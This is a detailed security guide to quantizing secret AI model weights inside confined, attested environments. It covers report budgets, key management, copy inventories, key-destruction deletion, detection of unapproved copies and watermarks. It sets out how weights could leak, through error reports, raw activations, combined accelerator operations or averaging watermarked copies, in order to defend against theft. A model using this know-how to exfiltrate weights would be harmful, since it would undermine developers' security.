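| Step | Published rule | Extension to quantization |
|---|---|---|
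| Recipe | Thiergart and colleagues, SL5: lower-risk models run outside the Weight Enclaves | Using such a model to develop the recipe |
| Request | RAND, SL3: several people, including an executive, approve any copying of the full weights. Thiergart and colleagues, SL5: two people authorise weight operations | Treating a quantized copy as a full copy; the four items in the request |
| Program | RAND, SL3: two people approve changes to sensitive code. Thiergart and colleagues, SL5: only tested and signed code runs | A converter that accepts settings but no code |
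| Calibration data | Thiergart and colleagues, SL5: outside data waits in a staging area until it passes screening | Applying this to calibration text |
| Serving store | RAND, SL3: a few centrally managed locations hold all the weights | A program that can write to only one of them |
| Report | Thiergart and colleagues, SL5: systems can aggregate results inside the enclave to reduce what leaves | Fixed fields and a 10 MB budget |

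The first step can happen outside the boundary because a recipe contains settings, not weights. A small internal model from the same family is a better test than an open model because it shares the secret model's layer types and file layout. An open model may have different outliers or route its tokens differently, so some recipes that work on it will fail on the real model. It is also an outside file, and Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk, according to Help Net Security. Keeping the test model outside the boundary limits the harm it could do if someone has tampered with it.

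RAND's rule on copying doesn't mention quantization. Its examples are a new data centre and a duplicated production model. But a quantized copy is a complete working model, so the rule should apply to it too. An executive can't sensibly review every trial, but the rule lets one approval cover a predetermined number of copies. For example, an executive could authorise five trial copies of one model on condition that the team deletes four, and a second engineer could then approve each run.

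The converter should accept only settings, so that most changes don't need a code review. An engineer could then reduce the group size from 32 to 16 by submitting a new request, and would need a new program only for changes such as a new rounding algorithm. At SL4, RAND also requires at least 24 hours to pass between when someone proposes a change to this kind of code and when it is approved, so that other people have time to notice and block a malicious change.

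GPTQ's usual calibration set is about 1 MB, so it is easy to send in. The program should receive it as a plain list of token numbers, which leaves little for a malicious file to exploit. The text itself could still be harmful, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Having the source model write the calibration text avoids the need to import any.

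Calibration data only needs to travel inward. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that use data diodes, devices that pass data in only one direction. A diode would suit the calibration feed, and a second one could carry the report out.

### Choosing among RAND's interfaces

At SL3, RAND permits three kinds of interface to the weights. The last column suggests a use for each in quantization.

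| Interface | Limits | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse | Only the approved functions | Making the copy that goes into service |
| Arbitrary code with limited output | Total output of, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year; at most 100 people | Trying out a new method |
| Free access on an isolated network | No outside connections and no storage devices in or out; at most 50 people | Investigating faults that the other two can't explain |

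Certifying a function requires checking for indirect leaks of the weights as well as direct copying of the file. RAND warns that a function returning a single weight reveals the whole model if someone calls it often enough, and that an engineer can also extract weights through code that runs the model with an arbitrary loss function. A confined quantization job has a similar weakness because its error figures depend on the weights. An engineer who could choose any calibration text and repeat the job without limit would learn a little more about the weights each time. The developer therefore needs to approve the calibration sets and limit the number of reports.

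The second interface lets an engineer test a quantization library before anyone reviews it. At the 400 KB per hour in RAND's example, a full 10 MB report would take 25 hours to arrive. The unreviewed library must not write to the serving store, because the servers would then run a file made by unreviewed code. The experiment can delete its quantized copy after measuring it.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls, adapted from a US government catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, to address 31 highly feasible lines of attack. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. A confined job can't substitute for such a programme, because it depends on the access controls, logs and locked rooms around it.

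### What the report contains

For example, a model might have 60 layers with 384 experts each, and three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 weights in each expert. That makes 69,120 expert matrices and just over a trillion parameters. Including the attention layers and other parts, the converter handles about 70,000 matrices.

| Field | Form | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Output error after conversion | 16-bit number per matrix | 140 KB |
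| Output error with plain rounding | 16-bit number per matrix | 140 KB |
| Calibration tokens received | 16-bit number per matrix, up to 65,535 | 140 KB |
| Largest weight relative to the average | 16-bit number per matrix | 140 KB |
| Share of the error from the worst 1% of inputs | 16-bit number per matrix | 140 KB |
| Failure code | One of 256 codes per matrix | 70 KB |
| Test results | Pass or fail for the source and the copy on 20,000 questions | 5 KB |
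| Divergence, perplexity, file size, file hash and recipe version | Fixed fields | Under 1 KB |

The total is just under 0.8 MB. A budget of 10 MB per job leaves more than 9 MB for follow-up questions about particular layers.

A full 10 MB report is 0.0018% of the size of a 563 GB NVFP4 copy. Someone would need more than 56,000 full reports to exfiltrate that copy, or 25,000 to exfiltrate the 250 GB two-bit copy. At one report per working day, or 250 a year, exfiltrating the two-bit copy would take a century. A year's reports total 2.5 GB, or 1% of the two-bit copy, which matches the annual share that RAND suggests for arbitrary code. All the engineers working on the model have to share this limit.

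Every byte should count towards the budget, however harmless it looks. If someone has tampered with the program, a column labelled "error" may contain something else, and checking that the numbers are plausible might not expose it. Fixed fields at least set the maximum size in advance and let a simple device at the boundary reject anything longer. At SL4, RAND requires all interfaces to the outside to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code.

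Some ordinary debugging output has to stay inside, including tensor dumps, which copy part of the model. One of the example's expert matrices takes only 8.3 MB in NVFP4, so if dumps were allowed, a 10 MB report could contain a whole matrix.

Raw activations can reveal the weights. A linear layer's output is its weights multiplied by its inputs, so anyone who has the inputs and outputs for enough different tokens can solve for the weights. A full set of activations also takes up several gigabytes, far over the report's size limit.

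Nobody can know in advance what free-form logs will contain. For example, a library's error message may print part of a tensor. RAND requires every communication at SL4 to be identifiable as one of a small set of well-understood behaviours, and a numbered failure code meets that requirement much more easily than a paragraph of text. The models' written answers to test questions also stay inside, where a grading program labels them and adds only the labels to the report.

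A small report can still reveal secrets other than the weights, because the number of layers and the pattern of their errors are clues to the model's design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations to limit where complete algorithmic insights are kept and to restrict access to people who need to know. The report can identify layers by number, with the key available only to engineers who work on that model.

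### Finding the cause of a bad layer

If the report shows an output error of 9% for one expert matrix and about 0.5% for its neighbours, the other fields often narrow down the cause.

| Other fields for that matrix | Likely cause | Setting to try |
|---|---|---|
| 37 calibration tokens; 0.6% error with plain rounding | GPTQ fitted the matrix to too little text | Plain rounding |
| Many tokens; 9% error with plain rounding too; a very large maximum weight | Outliers make the grid too coarse | Smaller groups, or BF16 |
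| Many tokens; most of the error comes from a few inputs | A few channels have large activations | AWQ's scaling |
| Failure code for an unstable inverse | Too little damping | More damping |

As a last resort, the program can also automatically keep any matrix in BF16 if its error stays above a threshold. Each of these matrices takes up 21 MB more than it would in NVFP4, so a hundred of them add 2.1 GB, or 0.4% of the copy's size. If the serving software can mix formats among experts, accepting this increase is often easier than finding the cause of the error.

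When the cause matters but remains unclear, the engineer can request more detail from a fixed menu. A 64-bin histogram of a matrix's rounding errors takes 256 bytes, so histograms for a hundred matrices would use only 26 KB of the budget. The engineer can also build an artificial layer outside the boundary, with the same shape and similar outliers, and try to reproduce the fault there with ordinary tools. If neither method reveals the cause, one of the few people with access to the isolated network can examine the real layer.

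### Attestation and key release

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. A key management service (KMS) holds the keys to the encrypted weights and checks this statement before it releases them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the procedure for inference only. For quantization, it could work as follows:

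1. The security team builds the converter from its reviewed source code and records the program's measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters the program. A second team repeats the build and checks that the result is identical.
2. The converter starts in a TEE and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurement and the public key.
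3. The KMS checks the signature and the measurement, and confirms that debugging is off. It also looks for an approved request that names this converter and these source weights.
4. The KMS encrypts the key to the source weights with the temporary public key and sends it to the converter. Only the running converter can decrypt it.
5. The converter decrypts the weights inside the TEE, quantizes them and encrypts the copy with a new key.
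6. The KMS releases the new key only to a serving program that passes its own attestation.

The search for an approved request in step 3 and the new key in steps 5 and 6 are extensions of the published procedure.

The location of the KMS matters because anyone who controls it can decrypt the weights. A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could rewrite its access policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's rules for SL4 and SL5 effectively require a KMS inside a TEE. Quantization uses separate TEEs for converting and serving, so putting the KMS in a third may be most practical. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights. This suits quantization because a team may convert a given model only a few times.

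The converter doesn't fit RAND's SL4 rule as written. Code in the TEE may decrypt the weights, run inference and return the model's response, but it "cannot output weights". A converter has to output weights, although in encrypted form, so the security team would need to approve it as a separate program with this one exception.

At SL5, RAND lets developers store weights either in specialised hardware that supports only inference and fine-tuning, or on a completely isolated network that no more than 50 GB of data may leave per month. A developer would therefore have to quantize the model on the isolated network and then load the copy into the specialised hardware, which is allowed to leave the network with the weights inside. Under the 50 GB limit, an NVFP4 copy of a trillion-parameter model would take 11 months to leave as ordinary data.

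The draft SL5 standard is easier to apply. Thiergart and colleagues place training, inference, fine-tuning and other operations that need direct access to the weights inside Weight Enclaves, and quantization is clearly one of these operations. Converting and serving the model in the same enclave also avoids a physical delivery between enclaves.

The choice of rounding method affects how much hardware the TEE must cover. Plain rounding doesn't need a GPU. A processor that converted a billion weights per second would finish a trillion in 17 minutes. GPTQ benefits from a GPU, but a single one may be enough. Using only one avoids relying on the connections between GPUs, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude from their analysis. Testing the finished copy still requires a server full of connected GPUs.

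### What confidential computing does not cover

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the reviewers miss a bug that puts weights into the report, the converter will still pass every check.

When the team replaces a converter because of a security flaw, an attacker may still be able to start the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise removing a retired program's access to the KMS.

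An attacker who controls the host machine might also leak the weights by combining individually harmless operations. Thiergart and colleagues write that current commercial accelerators can't prevent this, and suggest having firmware check the order of operations or allowing only larger operations that reviewers have checked in combination. Either should be simpler for quantization than for training, because a converter repeats the same short sequence for every layer. But Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both as an open question even for ordinary workloads.

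Physical attacks also remain possible. RAND wants the TEE to resist them at SL4, but Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial threat models exclude such attacks. They also report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. A developer that uses these chips still needs locked rooms and guards.

The TEE also protects the weights only while a program is using them. If training left an unencrypted BF16 file on a disk, a thief can ignore the converter and take that file. Encrypted files carry some risk too, because a thief can keep them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

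### Quantization libraries

A quantization library reads every weight and usually depends on many other packages. RAND warns that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review because of their dependencies, and that securing or replacing one would take very significant effort. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list PyTorch and TensorFlow among the software whose flaws could endanger a TEE, and recommend starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

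The converter's build and runtime settings can reduce the risk:

- The security team pins every package to an exact version and hash, and installs it from an internal store. Pinning prevents silent changes but also keeps old bugs in place, so someone has to review and apply security updates.
- The library runs in its own process. It can read the source weights and calibration data and write to one output folder, but it has no access to keys or other models.
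- The process has no network access. Many libraries download tokenizers, datasets or model code when they run, so the team has to supply these in advance.
- The program reads and writes weights in a format such as safetensors, which stores a description of the tensors followed by their raw values. Older PyTorch files often use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file.

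The general requirements for minimal outside code and pre-approved software are published, but this combination of settings extends them. A supply-chain certificate can't replace the review. RAND calls for software that meets level 3 of SLSA, a standard for showing how a developer built a program, but notes that SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies or detect malicious code that the supplier added on purpose.

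A simpler rounding method can avoid much of this work. A plain-rounding converter for FP8 or NVFP4 can be a short program that needs little outside code. GPTQ and AWQ also have to run parts of the model, which requires far more software. If a copy calibrated with GPTQ or AWQ is only slightly more accurate, the extra code to review may be a good reason to stay with plain rounding.

### What confinement costs

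Confinement slows experiments down. At SL4, ten successive changes to the converter's code require at least ten days of waiting, while an engineer with direct access might try all ten in an afternoon. Ten changes to the settings need only ten approvals, so anticipating the useful options when writing the program saves time. RAND also expects the security reviews of sensitive actions at SL3 to cause significant delays.

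Debugging is also harder, because a TEE disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters. Engineers can turn them on when they run the converter on the test model. The KMS must not release the real keys to a program in debug mode, since anyone monitoring that program could then read the weights.

Outages create the most pressure to allow exceptions for direct access. If a new copy starts giving broken answers at night, an engineer with direct access might find the fault within an hour. The developer can prepare by keeping the last working copy available, approving a plain FP8 recipe in advance and having a second approver on call. At SL3, a few authorized people can also inspect the weights on the isolated network in an emergency.

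At SL5, RAND would never allow anyone to breach security policy to restore service, even by connecting an outside device to debug a critical fault. The US government text that Thiergart and colleagues adopt for two-person approval is slightly more flexible. Under it, organisations should consider the risk when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response, but a commercial outage would rarely qualify.

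### Direct access, a confined job or QAT

The other way to avoid direct access is quantization-aware training, which removes the separate conversion job.

| | Direct access | Confined job | QAT inside the training system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | Every engineer on the job | Nobody in normal operation | Anyone with direct access to the training system |
| Extra code that reads the weights | Whatever the engineer installs | One reviewed converter | Changes to the training code and an export step |
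| Trying a new setting | Minutes or hours | A new request and another run | More training |
| Debugging | Ordinary tools | Fixed reports and a menu of follow-up questions | The training team's tools |
| Works on a finished model | Yes | Yes | Only with further training |
| Fit with RAND's SL3 interfaces | Only on an isolated network | Yes, if the security team certifies the converter | Depends on how the training system controls access |

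Direct access is reasonable for public models and for private ones that don't need SL3. For anything more sensitive, the convenience doesn't justify the risk, because one engineer or compromised laptop could expose the whole model.

QAT avoids the need to pass the source weights to a separate program. It also fits a proposal by Pattern Labs and Anthropic to train and finish a model inside a TEE and encrypt it there for serving, so that even the developer's own staff can't read the weights. But their paper leaves the design of such a training system open, and training software is much larger and harder to review than a converter. The training system also still holds the high-precision master weights.

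A developer with a finished BF16 model should therefore use a confined job. For its next model, QAT is attractive if the developer already knows which four-bit format its servers will use and can secure the training system as well as the confined job. Even if it uses QAT, it should keep the confined converter, because new chips may need another format, as with NVIDIA's NVFP4 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

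## Recording, protecting and deleting the copies

A developer that can quantize a model on request soon has many copies to protect, and a thief needs only one of them. Suppose it serves a trillion-parameter model in FP8 on older chips and in NVFP4 on newer ones. In each format, three trial copies fail its tests before a fourth passes. It sends the passing copy to four data centres, one of which belongs to a cloud partner, and keeps a backup. Counting the failed trials, it now has 16 quantized files totalling about 12,500 GB.

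RAND accepts that an organisation at SL2 may have untracked copies on its internal network, for example because researchers copied the weights to another server. The SL2 rules still apply to every copy, so the organisation must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search the network for them. Weights may exist only on servers with built-in access control and encryption, and nobody may save them as an ordinary file on an arbitrary file system. RAND also wants all copies kept on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this.

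### One record for each copy

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for each phase of an AI system's life, asks developers to maintain a central inventory of "production ML models". Failed trials never reach production, so a literal reading would leave out six of the 16 files, the ones people most easily forget. The inventory should list every copy, with each entry made before the converter writes the file.

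The table shows the record for one of the 16 files, the NVFP4 copy at the cloud partner's data centre.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | BF16 weights, release 3, with their hash | Finding every copy if the source turns out to be faulty |
| Recipe | NVFP4, plain rounding, converter version 2.4 | Making the copy again |
| Hash | One for the weights and one for the encrypted file | Recognising duplicates and detecting changes |
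| Location | Partner site, storage cluster B | Knowing which network connections lead out |
| Key | The key's number, never the key itself | Cutting off or deleting this copy alone |
| Owner | One engineer and a deputy | Having someone to ask |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Making deletion the default |
| Protection | SL3, same as the source | Showing whether anyone has lowered it |

The record of a copy calibrated with GPTQ also needs a hash of the calibration text. A separate hash of the encrypted file lets storage staff check that file without having the key.

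Each copy needs its own record, even if its weights are identical to another copy's, because it has a different location and may have a different expiry date. Only a few people should be able to read the whole inventory, since a thief could use it to find every copy.

Forgotten storage is a risk. RAND cites a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, three times the combined size of all 16 files.

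### Should a copy inherit its source's protection?

By default, a quantized copy gets the same protection as its source unless tests justify less. This default rests mainly on RAND's warning that one less secure copy can undo the protection of the rest. Suppose a thief has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing each of 15 well-guarded copies and a 10% chance of stealing the sixteenth. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of a theft is 11.3% a year. Making the 15 copies perfectly secure would only lower it to 10%.

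The default also applies before any test results exist. Someone could steal a copy as soon as the converter has written it, which may be days before the team knows what the copy can do.

One objection to this rule is that even a trial copy that produces gibberish would need the same guarded storage and approvals as the company's best model. Engineers who consider the rule pointless may also work around it and create the untracked copies it is meant to prevent.

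The default can also be too lenient, because the rounding may have weakened the copy's refusals or brought back unlearned material. The source's level should therefore be the minimum.

The cost of protection is a weak reason to store failed trials less securely, because the developer can delete them. Cost matters more for a copy that has a real use at a lower level of protection, such as a deliberately weakened version for a customer's own servers. Brown and colleagues found that heavily compressed weights can regain much of their ability, so before lowering the protection, the developer should retrain the copy briefly and then run the dangerous-capability tests.

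The partner's copy is the hardest to protect to the same level as the source. At SL3, RAND doesn't allow third-party services to access the weights or other organisations to share the machines that store them. The partner would have to provide dedicated machines on a network reserved for sensitive data, and the developer would have to keep control of the key. If the partner can't offer this, the developer should serve the partner's customers from its own sites.

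### Do frameworks and laws mention quantized weights?

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models. According to its glossary, one model may have many versions, such as those with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. The glossary doesn't list quantized versions among its examples, but they fit the description.

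According to ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, an article from an association of security professionals, the Code asks developers to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store model parameters. They must also prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices. A quantized copy still contains the model's parameters in rounded form, so all 16 files seem to belong in the registry.

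The Code may still let a developer give a weak copy less protection. Its security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose parameters the public can download, and the glossary defines "model" as a single version for such comparisons. A developer could therefore argue that a badly damaged four-bit copy is exempt even though the model it was made from isn't. But judging the copy only by its current capability would ignore what a thief could recover by retraining it.

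The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission begins enforcement on 2 August 2026.

*Safety Security Framework* (2025), the research organisation METR's example for a hypothetical developer, refers to "unreleased model weights". This phrase covers a quantized copy of a secret model, but is ambiguous if the developer has released another version of that model. RAND's advice on calculating output limits does mention 4-bit weights.

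None of this wording states that a quantized copy inherits its source's security level. A developer can remove the doubt by defining "weights" in its own framework as any file from which someone could recover a working version of the model. A reviewer should check whether the framework includes such a definition.

The Code's reporting rules also affect record-keeping. Developers who sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that their model was involved. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires this first report to name the model and describe the known chain of events. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Without an inventory, a developer could spend most of the first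 five days working out which file is missing. Because the developer must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years, it should keep a copy's inventory record even after deleting the copy.

### Signing and encrypting a copy

A digital signature lets a server check that a file came from the approved converter and that nobody has changed it since. RAND's guide recommends hashes and signatures for this purpose. For the partner's copy, the process could work as follows:

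1. The converter divides the 563 GB of weights into 4 GB pieces and calculates a hash of each, 141 in total.
2. It adds the source, the recipe and the protection level to the list of hashes.
3. The key management service signs the list with a private key that never leaves the service.
4. Before running the model, the partner's server checks the signature with the matching public key and recalculates the hashes.

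If someone changes a single bit of a weight, the hash of that piece no longer matches and the server rejects the file. Since the signature also covers the protection level, nobody can relabel an SL3 copy as SL1 without being detected.

A signature shows where a quantized file came from, but not that the model is safe. It also doesn't keep the weights secret, because a thief can run the file on a server that doesn't check the signature.

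At SL2, RAND requires at least 256-bit encryption for stored weights and a key management system. The developer can go beyond these rules by giving each copy a separate key, which lets it cut off or delete the partner's copy without interrupting the other sites. Encrypting a 563 GB file again for another site takes less than five minutes at 2 GB per second. Separate keys don't make a successful theft any less serious, because a thief with one file and its key still has the whole model.

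### Deleting a copy by destroying its key

Deleting a file often removes only its entry in the file system. The data can survive in backups, in snapshots (saved states of a storage system) and in the spare blocks of a solid-state drive. If these contain only encrypted data, destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, which is much easier to erase completely than 563 GB of data.

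When the partner's copy expires, the developer can delete it in five steps:

1. The partner's servers stop running the model and shut down, which clears the decrypted weights from their memory.
2. The key management service destroys the key and every backup of it.
3. The security team tries to decrypt a piece of the file and confirms that it can't.
4. The partner deletes the encrypted file to free the space.
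5. The owner adds the deletion date to the inventory record and keeps the record.

Destroying the encryption key fails to delete a copy if the weights ever reached a disk unencrypted, or if someone has already copied both the file and the key. RAND rules out key retrieval systems and other alternative means of access at SL5. A developer at a lower level may keep a recovery key for emergencies, and deletion can fail if they forget to destroy that too. Many cloud key services wait several days before destroying a key so that customers can reverse a mistake, and the copy isn't gone until that period ends.

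Failed trials can expire automatically, for example after seven days. The system should warn the owner of a copy in service well before it expires, because destroying the copy's key without notice would cause an outage.

RAND's guide advises developers to back up model weights regularly, but each backup is another copy to protect. A developer can keep fewer copies by backing up the source model and the quantization recipe, which the converter can use to remake the quantized copy. One ready-made copy in each format is still worth keeping for outages.

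### Noticing an unapproved copy

An inventory contains only the copies that people have recorded, so the security team also has to look for others.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A job reads every layer without an approved request | A conversion by a careless colleague | Reading spread over many jobs; a copy of only part of the model |
| A new file is about a quarter or half the size of the source | An ordinary four-bit or eight-bit copy | A copy in several pieces; a more compressed copy; a copy that exists only in memory |
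| A file has the same hash as a known copy | An exact duplicate | Any newly rounded copy |
| A file's numbers closely match the source weights | A readable copy in a known format | An encrypted copy; an unfamiliar format |
| Someone opens a decoy file | A person searching for weights | A person who knows where the real weights are |

The first check needs refining, because every server that loads the model also reads every layer. If servers start 2,000 times a month and the check wrongly flags 1% of those starts, the team must investigate 20 false alarms a month. Checking how much each job writes to disk removes most of them. A server that loads the NVFP4 copy reads 563 GB and writes almost nothing, while a job that makes this copy reads 2,000 GB and writes 563 GB.

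The size check depends on the source's format. An NVFP4 copy is 28% of the size of a BF16 source but 56% of the size of an FP8 one. If the source already has four-bit weights, another four-bit copy will be about the same size, and a search for files a quarter or half the source's size will miss it.

If the file is readable, comparing its weights with the source weights is more reliable. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution, plain INT4 rounding with groups of 128 introduces a mean squared error of only about 1.3% of their variance, so the correlation between the copy and its source is about 0.99. For unrelated models, the correlation should be close to zero. A sample of 10,000 weights is enough to distinguish a copy from an unrelated model, but the comparison has to take place inside the protected boundary because it uses the source weights.

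From SL2 upward, RAND recommends a log that nobody can edit. An intruder who could delete entries could hide the conversion. At SL3, RAND also recommends decoys and automated detection of unusual activity. These checks are still better at finding a copy left over from a colleague's forgotten experiment than one made by a skilled thief, so limiting who can make copies is the stronger protection.

### Watermarks that identify a stolen copy

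A forensic watermark is a hidden message in the weights that helps the owner recognise a stolen model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes watermarking as two functions, one that changes the weights to carry a message and another that recovers the message from the changed weights.

A common technique spreads each bit of the message over many weights. The owner secretly chooses R weights and assigns each a sign, +1 or −1. To store a 1, the owner adds the sign times a small amount γ to each weight, and to store a 0, subtracts it. To read the bit, the owner multiplies each weight by its sign and sums the results. The mark contributes +Rγ to the sum for a 1 and −Rγ for a 0. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving noise of about σ√R, where σ is their standard deviation.

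Brown and colleagues set γ, the change to each weight, to 6σ/√R, where R is the number of weights that carry one bit. Over those R weights, the mark contributes a total of 6σ√R, which is six times the noise. With 10,000 weights per bit, each weight changes by only 0.06σ.

Their test put a 128-bit message in one layer, recording details of the layer's use such as the time and the data centre. The researchers added check bits for correcting errors, and arranged the mark to avoid the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights. Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on an A100. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message.

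The error correction has little margin at an error rate of 3%. The code adds 64 check bits to the message, for a total of 192 bits if its unused positions stay empty. At that rate, about six of them would be wrong, and the code can correct seven.

Brown and colleagues say the watermark is effective and needs few resources, and they consider it the most promising of their three defences. It does need few resources, but its effectiveness is less certain because they didn't test deliberate removal. They also retrained a model on far less text in this test than in their compression experiment, which used about 830 times as much.

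A mark like this should still be readable after plain four-bit rounding. In INT4 with groups of 128, neighbouring values are about 0.4σ apart, so a change of 0.06σ moves only about 15% of the weights to a different value. Each of those weights moves by the full 0.4σ, so the average change is still 0.06σ. The rounding errors increase the noise by less than 1%. GPTQ changes weights more than plain rounding does, so a developer would have to test it separately.

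Published tests of other watermarks mostly support this, although each paper tested its own method. *SEAL* (2025) reports an average bit error rate of 0.95% for an owner with access to the weights, after attacks that included fine-tuning, quantization and model merging. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its mark survived quantization, fine-tuning and distillation. *VertMark* (2026), which covers models for specialised fields such as finance, found that INT4 quantization substantially weakened its mark in several settings. The text-generating models in that test also became much less useful, so a thief might not want those copies.

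If a watermark in the source weights survives quantization, it carries the same message in every copy, so it can identify the model but not the copy that leaked. To trace a leak to the partner's site, the converter has to add a different message to each copy. Sixteen bits are enough to number 65,536 copies. But each marked copy is then a different file with its own hash, so the earlier test results no longer strictly apply to it. Putting the watermark in a layer that stays in BF16 leaves the quantized layers identical, so a short comparison with the tested copy may be enough, without repeating the tests.

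Someone who steals two differently marked copies can weaken both marks by averaging the weights. If the copies are otherwise identical, averaging two reduces each mark from six times the noise to three times, and averaging four reduces it to 1.5 times. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) includes tests of this kind of attack on copies with a separate mark for each user, and tests of conversion to eight and four bits. A developer that marks its copies individually should run the same tests.

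To read a mark in the weights, the owner must also get hold of the stolen file, and may never do so if the thief uses the model privately. Some marks can be read from a model's answers instead, though the owner still needs some way to query the stolen copy. *EmbTracker* (2026) uses such marks to trace a leak to one of several parties that train a model together, and reports that the marks withstand quantization.

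A watermark can show which site leaked the model, so that the developer can fix the weakness and take legal action. It is worth adding if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But it doesn't prevent theft or stop a thief from using the model, so it can't justify weaker protection elsewhere.

### A checklist for the reviewer

| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The request describes both the source and the copy | Format, size and bits per parameter for each |
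| The right people have approved a fixed number of copies | Names, date and number of copies |
| Only the reviewed converter can read the weights | Its version, signature and measurement |
| Only the encrypted copy and a small report can leave the job | Permitted destinations and the report's size limit |
| The inventory record exists before the job starts | Source, recipe, location, key number, owner and expiry date |
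| The copy has at least its source's protection | Its security level, or capability tests after retraining that justify a lower one |
| This exact file has passed its tests | Its hash, with accuracy, refusal and unlearning results beside the source's |
| The copy has its own key | The key number and a list of who can approve its release |
| Servers reject altered files | A log of a server refusing a deliberately altered copy |
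| The egress limit allows for compression | A calculation at two bits per parameter, shared by all sites |
| A partner's site meets the same standard | Dedicated machines, and a key that the developer controls |
| No failed trials remain | The date on which each key was destroyed |
| The inventory matches what is in storage | The latest search and an explanation of every difference |
| Expired copies are unreadable | A failed attempt to decrypt, and proof that no backup of the key remains |
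| Any watermark works | A successful reading from the finished quantized copy |
| Someone can report a theft in time | The person on call and the deadline, which is five days under the EU Code |
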